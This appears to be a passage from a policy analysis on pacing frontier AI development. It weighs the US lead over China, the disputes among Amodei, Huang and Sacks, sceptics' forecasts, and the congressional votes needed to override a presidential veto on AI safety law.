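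America could delay briefly without losing its lead over China. If that lead is about eight months, as the Institute for Progress estimates, a six-week delay would use up about a sixth of it, and a single 90-day wait more than a third. Repeated waits would soon use up the rest unless China also slowed or export controls held it back. Trump's objection is therefore much stronger against a long pause by one country than against modest delays or a verified agreement.

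Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, also signed the accord, but he has long been at odds with Amodei. At a conference in Paris in June 2025, he said that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei says about AI, and argued that developers make AI safe by working in the open instead of leaving it to a few companies. Openness lets more people find faults, but it doesn't address the worry about a model that is dangerous once anyone can copy it. Both men also have a commercial interest in the dispute, since a slowdown would make buying Nvidia's chips less urgent, and Amodei would gain from rules that his competitors found harder to meet. Huang's position matters to the White House. When the stock market fell in November, Trump intervened to have him reinstated as Nvidia's chief executive, thezvi reports.

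David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". Ya Libnan quotes him complaining that audits and evaluators are fixed costs that big labs can absorb but makers of small custom models cannot. Amodei would apply the law only to frontier companies, which addresses most of the complaint as long as legislators keep that limit. A smaller company that grew into a frontier developer would still face those costs just as it tried to catch up.

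Some people object to pacing because they doubt the forecasts of fast progress. Naam's figures show agents failing at much of the real work inside AI companies, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts put general AI around 2050. Someone persuaded by this evidence might give fast progress in the next few years a 5% chance, and in the game that person is right to refuse to pace now, even with a trustworthy rival. A sceptic can also reasonably say that slowing medical research for a danger that never comes would lead to deaths. Amodei, who is asking for a delay, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. This is a good argument against pacing now, but a weak one against promising to pace if independent measurements show that the sceptic was wrong.

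For now, the sceptics' position in Washington is strong. Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, points out that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. After the November elections, the Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives, so even if they all voted to override, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Voters are less divided, since four in five Americans want safety rules even if these slow AI down. Wiblin expects Congress to find majorities for narrower measures, such as protecting whistleblowers and making companies report incidents, which would at least give the rivals more shared facts.

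Wiblin guesses that it will take another public shock, at least as alarming as the Hugging Face break-in, to change Trump's mind or produce a majority that can override him. Such an incident would work like the published estimate in the game, because everyone would see it and know that everyone else had. But legislators, many of them new to the subject and facing angry voters, would have only days or weeks to act, so he wants people to draft the laws now.
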